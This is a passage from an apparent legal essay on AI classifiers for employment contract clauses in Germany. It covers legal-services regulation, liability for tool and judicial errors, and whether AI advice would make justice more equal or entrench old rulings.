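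A classifier for uploaded contracts is harder to defend on these grounds, because its users submit their own clause to find out whether it is void. If they also have to enter the contract's date and how the employer presented it, the program's review starts to resemble the individual examination that Smartlaw did not provide. The provider could reply that it wrote general software and is not involved in the user's matter. But the court gave weight to users' expectations, so a provider that advertises "your contract checked in seconds" weakens that argument.

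Whether a tool counts as a legal service also affects liability. A provider needs permission to offer a tool that counts as one, but can sell a tool that does not without the permission, professional duties and insurance that protect a lawyer's clients. In either case, consumers do not get a cheap tool from a properly insured provider.

Some claims services avoid the problem by registering as debt collectors. In 2019, the Federal Court of Justice allowed a registered company to pursue tenants' claims for excess rent and to assess those claims with an online calculator. Such a company owes its customers contractual duties, so a customer may be able to sue it for negligently rejecting or mishandling a good claim.

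### When the mistake is in a judgment

If a judge adopts the wrong classification, the employee's main remedy is an appeal. German law makes the state liable for an error in a judgment only if the judge's breach of duty was a criminal offence. EU law also makes the state liable when a court of last instance manifestly breaches EU law, but not for an ordinary mistake by a local court.

CEPEJ recommends that the state take responsibility, under "existing principles of governmental liability", for harm caused by judicial errors or failures of generative AI. In Germany, those principles exclude most errors in judgments, so a party who loses a small case and cannot appeal would usually bear the loss, whether the mistake started with the judge or the program.

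### Would wide use make justice more equal?

Supporters expect AI to bring legal help to people who cannot afford it now. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales predicted that AI would deliver justice "more quickly and at more proportionate cost". According to the guidance for English judges, a chatbot may be the only source of advice for some people without a lawyer. Without an automated classification, however imperfect, an employee with a 600-euro loss would often get no legal assessment.

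They also hope for more equal treatment, so that two employees with the same clause do not get different results because their cases reached different judges. Courts in Genoa and Pisa have worked with a university on a program that analyses earlier decisions, so that judges can check whether a new decision is consistent with them. But a model provides equal treatment only if everyone uses the same version and words the question in the same way. Equal treatment is therefore doubtful when people type their own questions into a chatbot, since a change of wording altered hundreds of labels in Braun's experiments. A court could standardise the model and the question, but it would then repeat any mistake in every case.

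The retired British judge Lord Sumption accepts using AI to manage and summarise large amounts of material but opposes replacing human judges with it, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. For contract clauses, the strongest reason to share his concern is that courts develop the law only when people bring cases. If the employee in the virtual options case had accepted a classifier's answer based on the earlier rulings, the old rule might still apply to everyone with a similar contract.

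Lawyers also advise clients to drop cases that contradict established rulings, so the problem is not new. But lawyers disagree, and some will take a case because they think the old ruling is wrong. If most people consult a few similar models, fewer challenges to old rulings may reach a court.

Claims services could have the opposite effect. A company with thousands of similar claims can afford a test case that no single employee would pay for. But it will bring one only if it notices that the law is open to challenge, and a classifier whose only outputs are "valid" and "void" cannot indicate that.
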